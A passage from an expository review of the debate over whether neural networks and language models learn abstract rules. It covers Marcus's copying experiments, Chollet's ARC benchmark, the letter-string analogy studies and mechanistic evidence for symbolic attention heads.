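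$$y = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4 + b),$$

where the $x_i$ are the four input digits, the $w_i$ are connection weights, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the correct digit is $t$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, a standard version of the method makes these changes:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t-y)\,x_i, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(t-y).$$

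The last input digit $x_4$ is 0 in every example, so $w_4$ never changes. The correct output $t$ is also always 0, while $y$ is always above 0, so the other weights can only decrease. The table shows one pass through the four examples, with all weights starting at zero and $\eta = 1$.

| Example | Output before the change | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
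| 0100 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.88 |
| 1110 | 0.09 | −0.59 | −0.47 | −0.59 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 0000 | 0.27 | −0.59 | −0.47 | −0.59 | 0 | −1.25 |

For the input 1111, the total is now about −2.9, which gives an output of 0.05. More training would bring the output closer to 0, because nothing in the data raises it.

The other three output units learn to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the fourth, because its equations contain only its own target and output. Marcus calls this *training independence*. The output units can share a hidden layer, but each still has to learn its own connections from that layer. Marcus (2020) reports in *The Next Decade in AI* that adding or enlarging hidden layers didn't change the result.

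Marcus tested whether the network failed only because its last unit had never taken the value 1 in training. He used a network with a fifth input that switched between copying the four digits and inverting them (so that 1110 becomes 0001), and trained it to invert all sixteen numbers but copy only the even ones. The last input and last output had therefore each taken the value 1 many times, but the network still couldn't copy 1111.

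Marcus found the same weakness in a well-known network by Jeffrey Elman that predicts the next word of a sentence. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", the network did not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Elman replied with a case where the network did generalize. Marcus objected that the rule in this case was not one-to-one and that the inputs lay within the range of the training data.

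Marcus explicitly rejects the broader conclusion that networks can't represent rules. A network with a strong connection from each input unit to the matching output unit, and no other connections, copies any number, but training on even numbers doesn't produce that network. One way around the problem is to let a single unit represent the whole number. If its output is $y = wx$, one example with input 6 and output 6 fixes $w$ at 1, and the network then copies every number.

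This works only for linear units, though, and useful networks nearly always include nonlinear ones. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) trained networks to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. The nonlinear networks' errors rose steeply on both sides of the training range, and networks with more strongly nonlinear units had larger errors.

Marcus also grants that 1110 is a sound inference, since no training output ends in 1. In Bayesian terms, people have a prior that favours treating the four columns alike, and this network doesn't. The network is a poor model of people when they extend a rule to everything, but it may be a good one when they don't. As an example of people not extending a rule to everything, Marcus cites an experiment in which they adjusted to false feedback about where they were pointing, but mostly near the places where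 they had received it.

In Marcus's view, the network cannot operate on *variables*. A line of computer code that copies $x$ into $y$ works for whatever value $x$ has, including values the program has never handled. Attaching a value to a variable is called *binding*. In the 2020 essay, Marcus argues that this machinery is the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably, but that it does not help with learning on its own. Marcus therefore proposes hybrids, which he and others call *neurosymbolic*, in which networks learn from data and symbolic programs represent and apply abstractions.

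### Syllables and seven-month-olds

Adults who copy 1111 have had years of arithmetic, so Marcus and three colleagues (1999) looked for the same ability in seven-month-old infants. They played the infants artificial sentences for about two minutes. Some infants heard ABA sentences such as *ga ti ga*, and the others heard ABB sentences such as *ga ti ti*. The test sentences, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, used only new syllables, so the infants could not tell them apart by how often one sound had followed another.

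The researchers measured how long each infant looked towards the light beside the speaker. On average the infants looked for 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 looked longer when it was unfamiliar. A second experiment removed a possible clue in the consonants, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. The third compared AAB with ABB, and all 16 infants told them apart. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so noticing that two neighbouring syllables matched would not have been enough. A simulated network of Elman's type failed because it learns separate connections for each word and has none for a new word.

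Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants extract rules such as "the first item is the same as the third". In *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*, Geambaşu, van Renswoude and colleagues set out to extend the Marcus study and then to replicate it closely. A later replication led by Geambaşu, with 96 infants in four laboratories, found no difference in looking time between familiar and unfamiliar patterns, so the evidence for the original conclusion is now weaker.

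Even the original result can be interpreted differently. Longer looking suggests that an infant noticed a change of pattern, but not how. An infant who is good at detecting repeated sounds could learn the pattern from those repetitions by ordinary statistical learning, and might have learned to detect them through seven months of listening. This does not affect the argument about the copying network, which depends only on the uncontroversial fact that adults can extend a rule to new items.

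### Skill and what it cost

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced ARC, objects instead to AI researchers' usual practice of measuring skill at some task, such as chess. A developer can raise skill without making the system any better at learning, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. With enough of either, the paper argues, a system can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and have almost no ability to generalize.

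Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The full formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. Stripped down, it is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

*Priors* are what the system knew about the task at the start, whether from evolution or a programmer. *Experience* is the relevant new information it then received. If two systems each start with one unit of priors and reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs 9 units of experience and the other needs 999, the first scores a hundred times higher.

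*Generalization difficulty* measures how far the test departs from the training examples. It is roughly the amount of code that would have to be added to the shortest program that fits the training examples for it to handle the test. For Marcus's binary numbers that amount is almost zero, because "return the input" fits the even numbers used in training and also works on the odd numbers in the test. So by Chollet's measure the network fails at a generalization of almost no difficulty, which makes the failure look worse than it does in Marcus's own account.

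*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that general intelligence is a matter of degree on this definition. Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because it depends on the length of a shortest program, as Ma and colleagues' measure of simplicity does. The relevant experience in a language model's training text would also be hard to total. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing a test. ARC tries to keep the denominator small by assuming only core knowledge, giving a few demonstrations and making each rule new. The score then measures how much skill a solver can reach with that limited knowledge and experience.

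Nothing stops an entrant from training on more data. The best entries in the 2025 ARC Prize competition trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. This was legitimate, but in Chollet's terms part of that score came from experience, and the percentage doesn't show how much.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, also questions whether his definition captures what people mean by intelligence. It accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence, but one speaker doubts that such a sprawling notion reduces to that, and the other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. This matters fairly little for the dispute about rules, because someone who rejects the definition can still agree that a score means less when the solver has practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

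### The failures that made the view persuasive

For several years, test results matched what Marcus and Chollet would have predicted. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) lists eight versions of the PGM matrix puzzles. In the neutral version, the training and test puzzles come from the same distribution, while each of the other seven leaves something out of training. In the extrapolation version, sizes and shades come from the lower half of the range in training and the upper half in testing. Barrett and colleagues' best network solved about 63% of the neutral puzzles but about 17% of the extrapolation puzzles. The second score is not far above the 12.5% expected by chance, and it is lower than the score of a model that saw only the answer options of the neutral puzzles.

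When the new values lay between the ones it had trained on, the network did about as well as on the neutral version. Marcus's account would lead one to expect this, since a rule like "each panel is darker than the last" covers all shades equally, whereas similarity to earlier examples helps only within the range of those examples.

Barrett and colleagues were more positive, concluding that networks can, "with important caveats", learn to infer and apply abstract principles. Both readings seem fair, since the network would have struggled to reach 63% on puzzles it had never seen if it had learned no relations at all, but its drop to 17% suggests that it had not learned them as general rules. However, the network also had to learn to process images from the same puzzles, so it may have failed to recognise the new shades before it could apply any rule. People who take such tests have already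 had plenty of practice with shades of grey.

The other main piece of evidence came from language models. Answering without extended reasoning, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although developers had enormously increased training data and computing power in between. If rules emerged from enough text, one would have expected a bigger rise. The Decoder reports that Chollet made the same point about GPT-4.5, one of the largest models OpenAI had trained by early 2025, which still lagged far behind people. These scores count against the idea that scale alone would solve the puzzles. They are less clear as evidence about rules, since a model that receives a picture as a string of digits can fail for other reasons.

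### Networks that compare

The most direct reply to Marcus is to build a network that passes the copying test. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) tried four ways of learning to copy five-digit binary numbers, again with even numbers for training and odd ones for testing. The plain network failed, as Marcus had found. A convolutional network, which slides one small set of weights along the digits, copied the odd numbers. It applies whatever it learns at one position to all the others, so the last column does not go untrained. The same design can learn to multiply by powers of two, which in binary means shifting every digit to the left.

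In a copying task, people see at once that each output digit belongs with the input digit in the same place. A plain, fully connected network lacks this information because every input unit connects to every output unit. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes copying as just one mapping among many for such a network. The network would learn the task exactly as fast if the order of the output units were scrambled before training.

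Neural networks have a similar problem judging whether two patterns are the same. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, varied the number of layers, the type of unit, the coding of the data and the size of the training set, but accuracy on new patterns never exceeded 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they added units that compute the difference between corresponding inputs, accuracy became almost perfect in one of their two arrangements. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) derives weights for a small network that tests for identity, and proves that the network must also accept some pairs that differ very slightly.

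Taylor Webb and colleagues have built several architectures around comparison, in which the part of the network that learns the rule receives only the relations between items. For three syllables, these relations could be coded as 1 for each pair that matches and 0 for each pair that doesn't, in the order first and second, first and third, second and third. Both *ga ti ga* and *wo fe wo* then become 0, 1, 0, while *wo fe fe* becomes 0, 0, 1. A network that has learned to answer "ABA" to 0, 1, 0 will do the same for new syllables if an earlier stage can tell them apart.

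In one of these networks, a memory stores each picture next to a label, and the part that learns the task processes only the labels. When a matching picture appears, the memory returns the earlier picture's label, much as a program looks up a value by its variable name. After training on a handful of shapes, the network applied its rules to unfamiliar shapes almost without error. *Slot Abstractors* extends the approach to panels with many objects, including those in PGM.

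Marcus could accept all of this, since he had already suggested in 1998 that an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the problem, and a network with a memory for labels and values is close to that. These networks show that variable binding is possible with neural parts, but not that an ordinary network will learn it from data, because in each case the comparison was designed by people who knew what kind of rule was coming.

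A better objection to Marcus's argument is that it covers only one kind of network with one kind of input. The result depends partly on how the items are coded. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) considers a learner that is shown AA, GG and LL as good words and AG and LM as bad ones, and must then judge YY and YZ. If each letter has its own unit, the units for Y and Z were never active in training. Swapping them in the second position would change nothing in the training data, so the learner has no basis for preferring YY to YZ. If each letter is instead a pattern over shared units, training on A and G also changes the connections that Y uses, and the network partly generalizes.

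Language models differ from Marcus's network in both respects. They represent each token as a pattern of thousands of numbers and apply the same weights at every position in the text, so what they learn about repeating one word can carry over to others. Researchers have since reported that such models contain symbol-like mechanisms that nobody designed. Marcus's derivation still holds for a token that never occurs in the training text. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the rest, so the score of a token that never comes next only goes down.

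### After models began to pass

Chollet's position changed in January 2025, after OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Chollet described the test as the most basic one possible. He thought a system that failed it had almost no ability to adapt to anything unfamiliar. Passing showed that a system had "non-zero fluid intelligence" and was doing more than recalling memorized skills, but, in his view, gave little indication of how close it was to people.

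Chollet made this concession about o3 but did not extend it to language models in general. Chollet attributed the advance to *test-time adaptation*, in which a system works on the particular puzzle it is given, for instance by reasoning at length or adjusting its own weights. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) maintained that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues credited the past year's progress to loops that repeatedly improve a candidate solution to each puzzle, and argued that models still reason well only in areas their knowledge covers.

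The distinction between pretraining and adaptation fits the timing of the scores well, but it less clearly supports the broader claim that learning from statistics does not yield rules. A reasoning model is still a network that learned its abilities from data, including the ability to work through an unfamiliar puzzle.

Marcus took the successes as confirmation of his view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A central file of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points, handled patterns with classical IF-THEN logic. Marcus called this "massive vindication" of his 25 years of arguing for hybrids. Marcus (2026) interpreted AI companies' use of harnesses, the software that manages a model's memory and tools, the same way.

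The example is weaker than Marcus suggests. Anthropic's developers supplied those branches, so they are no evidence about how a system acquires a rule it was not given. And if any model inside a conventional program counts as neurosymbolic, almost every deployed system would seem to count.

The ARC system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) is a better example for Marcus. Several copies of a language model write programs that transform the grids, test the programs, and pass the results to another stage for revision. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Its programs operate on variables in the sense Marcus had in mind, and the agents depend on being able to run them, which supports his claim that symbolic tools help. But the computer only executes the programs, while a trained network comes up with the rules by looking at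 the demonstrations. The 1998 argument gave little reason to expect networks to become good at finding rules this way.

Marcus doesn't regard hybrids as sufficient either. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a robotics experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of blocks has to be moved one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of trials with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded on 78% and the neural models never finished. Marcus notes that the hybrid was built for this one task, whereas a general system would have to work out for itself what each problem required. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus see persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning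 in large models.

In December 2026, with four teams above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ARC's organisers cited the recent AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has formalized it. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), they plan to launch a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones.

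## The view that trained networks do form abstract rules

Taylor Webb, who had designed networks to compare items, later argued that large language models learn to make similar comparisons without being designed to. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave the same puzzles to college students and to GPT-3, which had not been trained on them. GPT-3 matched or outperformed the students on most of them. When critics changed the puzzles, GPT-3's scores fell. The two sides still disagree about what the changed puzzles tested, and Webb has since looked for the rules inside the networks.

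### Digit matrices and letter strings

A *digit matrix* is a text version of a Raven's puzzle:

```
[2 3] [2 4] [2 5]
[7 1] [7 2] [7 3]
[4 6] [4 7] [   ]
```

In each row the left digit stays the same and the right digit goes up by one, so the answer is 4 8. Other digit matrices put the same three digits in a different order in each row, combine up to three rules, or use logic, as when one cell contains every digit found in two others. Webb and colleagues invented the format for their study, so GPT-3 could not have trained on it. The solver doesn't have to pick objects out of a picture. Picking out objects probably isn't what makes such puzzles hard for people, though, since the 40 students made about as many errors as other people had made on the original Raven's test.

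GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of digit matrix, though the best student solved every problem. When solvers had to write the answer themselves, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students'. At that ratio, if students solve 60% of some set of puzzles, GPT-3 solves about 74%. When solvers chose from a list of answers, its odds were 6.27 times the students'.

The letter-string problems were a systematic version of Hofstadter's. Each used one of six changes, such as replacing the last letter with its successor or repairing a broken sequence, with up to three complications. One complication was doubled letters, where if *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *iijjkkll* should change to *iijjkkmm*. Some problems used words instead of letters, so that if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *cold cool warm* should change to *cold cool hot*. GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.76 times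 those of 57 students, and most of its lead came from problems without complications.

GPT-3 also tended to fail where the students failed. Across problem types, its accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.70 for letter strings and 0.39 for digit matrices. Webb and colleagues take this as a sign of a human-like process. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suggest instead that people publish fewer solutions to puzzles they find hard, which leaves a model fewer to learn from. That could explain the result for letter strings, which a number of web pages discuss, but it explains the result for digit matrices poorly, because those were new.

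### Changing the alphabet

Hodel and West reordered the alphabet, printed the new order at the top of each problem and made the changes skip a letter. One of their items looks like this:

```
Alphabet:  xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

q a h v  ->  q a h m
k w b f  ->  ?
```

In this alphabet, the next two letters after *v* are *g* and *m*, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The next two letters after *f* are *z* and *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*. A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet won't find this rule, because *m* comes nine places before *v* there.

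GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types, while 121 students stayed close to their usual scores. It did about as well as the students only when removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters, tasks where every letter of the answer is already in the problem. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 did well only on problems likely to be in its training data. They also argue that comparisons with people prove little in either direction, because adults would outscore children on these puzzles, but nobody would infer that children can't reason by analogy.

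To check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet at all, Hodel and West also tested it without the skipped letter. They counted the result as a pass because GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one problem type. This threshold is lenient, since a model could lose two-thirds of its accuracy and still pass.

Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet by degrees. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three OpenAI models. These are the average accuracies over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

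| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On problems without complications, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. With even one complication, people got most problems wrong too, and their accuracy also dropped when symbols replaced the letters. GPT-3's figure for one complication excludes the symbol alphabets. So the evidence that people are robust and models are brittle comes mainly from the simplest rules.

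When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came after one that had moved in the new alphabets, it was right 100% of the time. When they asked which came before, it was right 97% of the time. So it could find the next letter on request, but it often failed when it had to infer from an example that the problem called for the next letter.

Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices as well. When they replaced the digits with other symbols, accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.2% for GPT-4 and from 71.5% to 70.4% for people. When they moved the blank away from the bottom right corner, GPT-4 fell to 47.7% while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4's ability to apply the rules evidently depended on where the blank was, but not on the particular digits. This may be because in the standard layout the answer is the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict. To fill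 an earlier blank, the model also has to use the cells after it.

### The dispute about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the changed alphabet had added a separate difficulty. They argued that solving such a problem requires converting letters into positions in a list, which takes precise counting, and that language models were known to count badly. They gave Hodel and West's problems, along with versions that didn't skip a letter, to people and to GPT-4. GPT-4 on its own did clearly worse than people, but when it could write and run programs, it did about as well.

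For the item above, GPT-4 wrote a program to look up each letter's position, counting from zero. The program gave 12, 13, 14, 15 for *q a h v* and 12, 13, 14, 17 for *q a h m*. GPT-4 concluded that the last position goes up by two, replaced *f* at position 6 with *t* at position 8, and answered *k w b t*. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. GPT-4 scored nearly the same on a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers made up for the purpose, so it had not simply memorized the published problems.

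GPT-4 with code matched people's performance but still made many errors. Webb and colleagues found that it solved 70 of 120 problems and failed all 20 that involved repairing a sequence. But 23 of its 50 errors followed an unintended rule that also fit the example. In one sorting problem, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the problem's rearranged alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits. So *h r q a j* could become either *j r q a h* or *h a q r j*, and only the first counts as correct.

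Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the puzzles require counting. A person can find *v* in the list, pass over *g* and arrive at *m* without knowing that *v* is the sixteenth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had also deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell seem right about how people can solve the puzzle, but GPT-4 may have no equally easy way to move along a list.

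One group of errors does support Webb's side. Ten problems involved extending a sequence by skipping a letter, and GPT-4 with code got nine of them wrong. In those nine, it used a step of one without running code to measure the step in the example. In the tenth, it measured the step and got the answer right.

The main comparison is flawed, however, because Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Either the code or the extra reasoning could have produced the gain. Camposampiero and colleagues' results on matrix puzzles suggest that reasoning can matter a lot, since reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones on long rows of arithmetic.

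The critics showed that the GPT models of 2022 and 2023 couldn't reliably apply a simple rule to an unfamiliar alphabet when they had to answer immediately. The models may still have had the rule, because a mistake at any step in applying it produces a wrong letter. GPT-4's programs are hard to explain as recall of old letter strings, but GPT-4 succeeded with the help of a tool, so its success is weaker evidence of what the network can do alone.

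Tests of later models provide only indirect evidence about this. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) gave simple letter-string problems in Latin letters, Greek letters and invented symbols to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. According to Lewis and Mitchell's summary, the models did poorly compared with people on the unfamiliar versions. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related task in which the strings encode relations between words. Claude 3 matched people on this task, while two other models did worse.

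Lewis and Mitchell left out reasoning models to test the original claim about simple prompts. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on their scores for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those scores are weak evidence about current models, which can work through an alphabet step by step before they answer.

### Three steps inside a language model

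Tracing how a network produces its answer is a more direct way to settle whether it uses a rule. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yang, Webb and colleagues, does this for Llama3-70B on the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had used to argue for symbols.

Llama is a transformer, a type of network that keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Its *attention heads* move information between tokens. A head compares the numbers at one position with those at earlier positions, then copies information mainly from the positions that match best.

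Suppose the prompt consists of *mo ke mo*, *ri ta ri* and the unfinished row *su pa*. According to Yang and colleagues, Llama completes it in three steps:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* match the third syllable of each complete row with the earlier syllable it repeats. They copy that syllable's place in the row and not its identity. Both *mo* and *ri* therefore receive the same label, "same as the first", or A.
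2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt collect these labels and continue the pattern. Both complete rows ended in A, so the next label should be A.
3. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* find the syllable that has the role A in the unfinished row and copy it to the output, which gives *su*.

The labels work like variables in Marcus's sense. To test this account, the researchers transplanted the output of individual heads from one prompt to another, a method known as *patching*. They used pairs of prompts like these:

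```
Prompt 1 (ABA):  mo ke mo   ri ta ri   su pa ?   answer: su
Prompt 2 (ABB):  ke mo mo   ta ri ri   pa su ?   answer: su
```

In both prompts, the complete rows end in the same syllables and the right answer is *su*; only the roles differ. Researchers can then insert a head's output from prompt 2 while the model is processing prompt 1. If the head carries only the syllable, the answer should still be *su*. If it carries the role, the model should treat prompt 1 as an ABB puzzle, and its answer should shift towards *pa*.

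The size of the effect is

$$s = \big(f^*(\text{pa}) - f^*(\text{su})\big) - \big(f(\text{pa}) - f(\text{su})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's score for a syllable before the patch and $f^*$ is its score afterwards. If *su* scored 9 and *pa* scored 4 before the patch, and they score 6 and 8 after it, then $s = 2 - (-5) = 7$.

Only a small share of the heads had large effects, and they were where the account predicted. Those in the early layers acted on the third item of each complete row, and those in the middle layers acted on the end of the prompt. The retrieval heads were in the later layers. To find them, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two syllables of the unfinished row, so a successful patch had to carry the syllable itself.

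Patching shows that a head can change the answer, but not that the model needs that head. Yang and colleagues therefore switched off the heads with the largest effects, a few more at a time. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

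The evidence for this task is good, though the patching used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The labels are also not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs retain traces of the specific tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces could explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. They see the results as evidence against the claim that networks need built-in machinery for symbols, but in favour of the older claim that abstract reasoning depends on symbols of some kind.

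### Does the model build the rule or select it?

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three kinds of heads in smaller models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Google's Gemma 2-2B completes 17% of ABA puzzles after one demonstration and 99% after ten. It uses largely the same heads throughout, but their effects grow up to eight times stronger as demonstrations are added. The same was true of simple letter strings such as *abc* to *abd*.

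Wessel recorded the heads' outputs in prompts with ten demonstrations and patched them into prompts with only one. Accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. With no demonstrations, patching 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The model then tended to complete an unfinished row such as *su pa* with *su* if the patch came from an ABA prompt and with *pa* if it came from an ABB prompt.

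Wessel also patched in outputs of the symbolic induction heads from prompts that shared no tokens with the new prompt. In Llama 3.1-8B, after one ABA demonstration, these patches worked as well as patches from prompts with matching tokens (83% in both cases). They were about two-thirds as effective as matching-token patches in Gemma, and about half as effective in Alibaba's Qwen 3-4B. So some models represent the rule more abstractly than others.

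Wessel concludes that demonstrations strengthen a process already in the model's weights. If that is right, the model selects ABA from rules it learned in training rather than constructing it on the spot. This supports Webb's view that networks acquire abstract rules, but it is also close to what Chollet means by retrieving a stored skill. It doesn't show what a model does with a rule if it developed no such heads for that rule in training.

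### What the training data must contain

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to find out where the labels come from. They measured the average difference between a network's activity when the third token had role A and when it had role B. They then added this difference to the activity on new puzzles and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. This *flip rate* should be high if the network has a general label for each role, and low if it has learned facts about particular tokens.

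| What the researchers varied | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training puzzles | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever had one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

When every token had only one role in training, the networks still solved nearly all the ordinary test puzzles, although their flip rate was near zero. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens the networks had seen only as A now appeared as B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with much larger vocabularies passed. Networks with the same score on an ordinary test can therefore have learned different things. Even with few tokens, the general labels eventually appeared if training continued long after accuracy had levelled off.

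The choice of architecture made little difference. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. This does not necessarily refute Marcus, whose copying network was also plain. Marcus gave each digit its own input unit, whereas Li and Webb's network, like a language model, represents a token by the same numbers wherever it appears. Li and Webb's test puzzles also used the training vocabulary, so the network never had to output a token that was absent from training.

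The small transformers reproduced only the first of Llama's three steps. They developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads, which Li and Webb suspect require training on a wider range of rules.

### Sixteen concepts and 1,600 puzzles

Deciding between ABA and ABB is about as simple as rule induction gets. ConceptARC-100, the large set of generated grid puzzles, is a much harder test, with 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models that anyone can download, so others can reproduce the results, but they did not test the strongest commercial models. The table gives the scores of the three best models on seven of the concepts.

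| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Extend to boundary | 80.7% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| Above and below | 73.4% | 75.3% | 57.0% |
| Inside and outside | 58.0% | 61.3% | 33.8% |
| Order | 40.3% | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Same and different | 36.3% | 44.1% | 17.7% |
| Count | 33.3% | 27.5% | 16.9% |
| Average of all 16 | 63.5% | 58.0% | 45.4% |

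The models did well when the rule depended on where something was and badly when they had to compare or count objects. The puzzles' format may explain part of the trouble with counting. ConceptARC usually shows a count as a separate bar, while the new puzzles draw coloured bars or stripes over the input grid, which is probably less common in training data.

The models were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test input for 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23.2%, so for about 70% of the puzzles it solved some inputs but not others. Overall, it solved 63.5% of the inputs. If it had either learned a puzzle's whole rule and applied it without error or learned nothing, it would have solved all ten inputs for 63.5% of the puzzles. If it had instead had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each input, it would have solved all ten for only about 1%, since $0.635^{10} \approx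 0.011$. The actual 23.2% lies between these two figures.

The model may have found a rule that covers only some cases, or it may have had the right rule and made mistakes in drawing the grid. The scores don't show which explanation is right, though *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) found that older models often predict new cases correctly without recovering the whole rule. Faulty puzzles probably aren't the main cause, because for 68.9% of the puzzles, all ten inputs had a correct answer from at least one model.

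The number of demonstrations seems to matter a great deal, at least for a small network. VARC, which has only 18 million parameters, learned from the demonstrations of all 1,600 puzzles and solved 17.6% of the test inputs. When Mondorf and colleagues gave it 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three, it solved 77.4% and got all ten inputs right for 58.3% of the puzzles. Both figures are higher than any reasoning model's, but to reach them VARC needed eight times as much of what Chollet calls experience of each rule.

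Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded a model's activity just after the third demonstration and averaged it over eight sets of demonstrations for the same rule. They then compared puzzles that shared a feature with puzzles that did not, and calculated how often the ones that shared it were closer together, where chance is 50%. For Qwen3.5-27B, at the layer where the grouping by action was strongest, the figures were:

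- 73.4% for the action, such as recolouring or moving an object
- 64.5% for the concept, such as *inside and outside*
- 62.5% for the layout of the grid
- 57.7% for the selector, the part of the rule that picks out which objects to change

The puzzles' appearance did not fully explain the grouping by action. When the researchers compared only puzzles with similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells, the figure fell by less than two percentage points, to 71.6%. Puzzles about moving objects were often close together even when their rules and scenes had little else in common. This supports Webb's side because it suggests that the model represents "move" as something that many different rules share.

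However, a rule such as "recolour the objects inside the rectangle" also has to specify which objects to recolour, and the model's activity reflected that part least. The finding is also weaker than the one about ABA puzzles because Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the model's activity to see whether its answers would change. The model may therefore not use these groupings to solve the puzzles.

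## The view that rules should be proposed, tested and then applied

A solver that gets only some of a puzzle's test inputs right, as Qwen3.5-27B often did on ConceptARC-100, may have found the right rule but made a mistake in applying it. A solver avoids such mistakes by writing its rule as a computer program. It can run the program on every demonstration to check that the rule fits, then run the same program on the test input.

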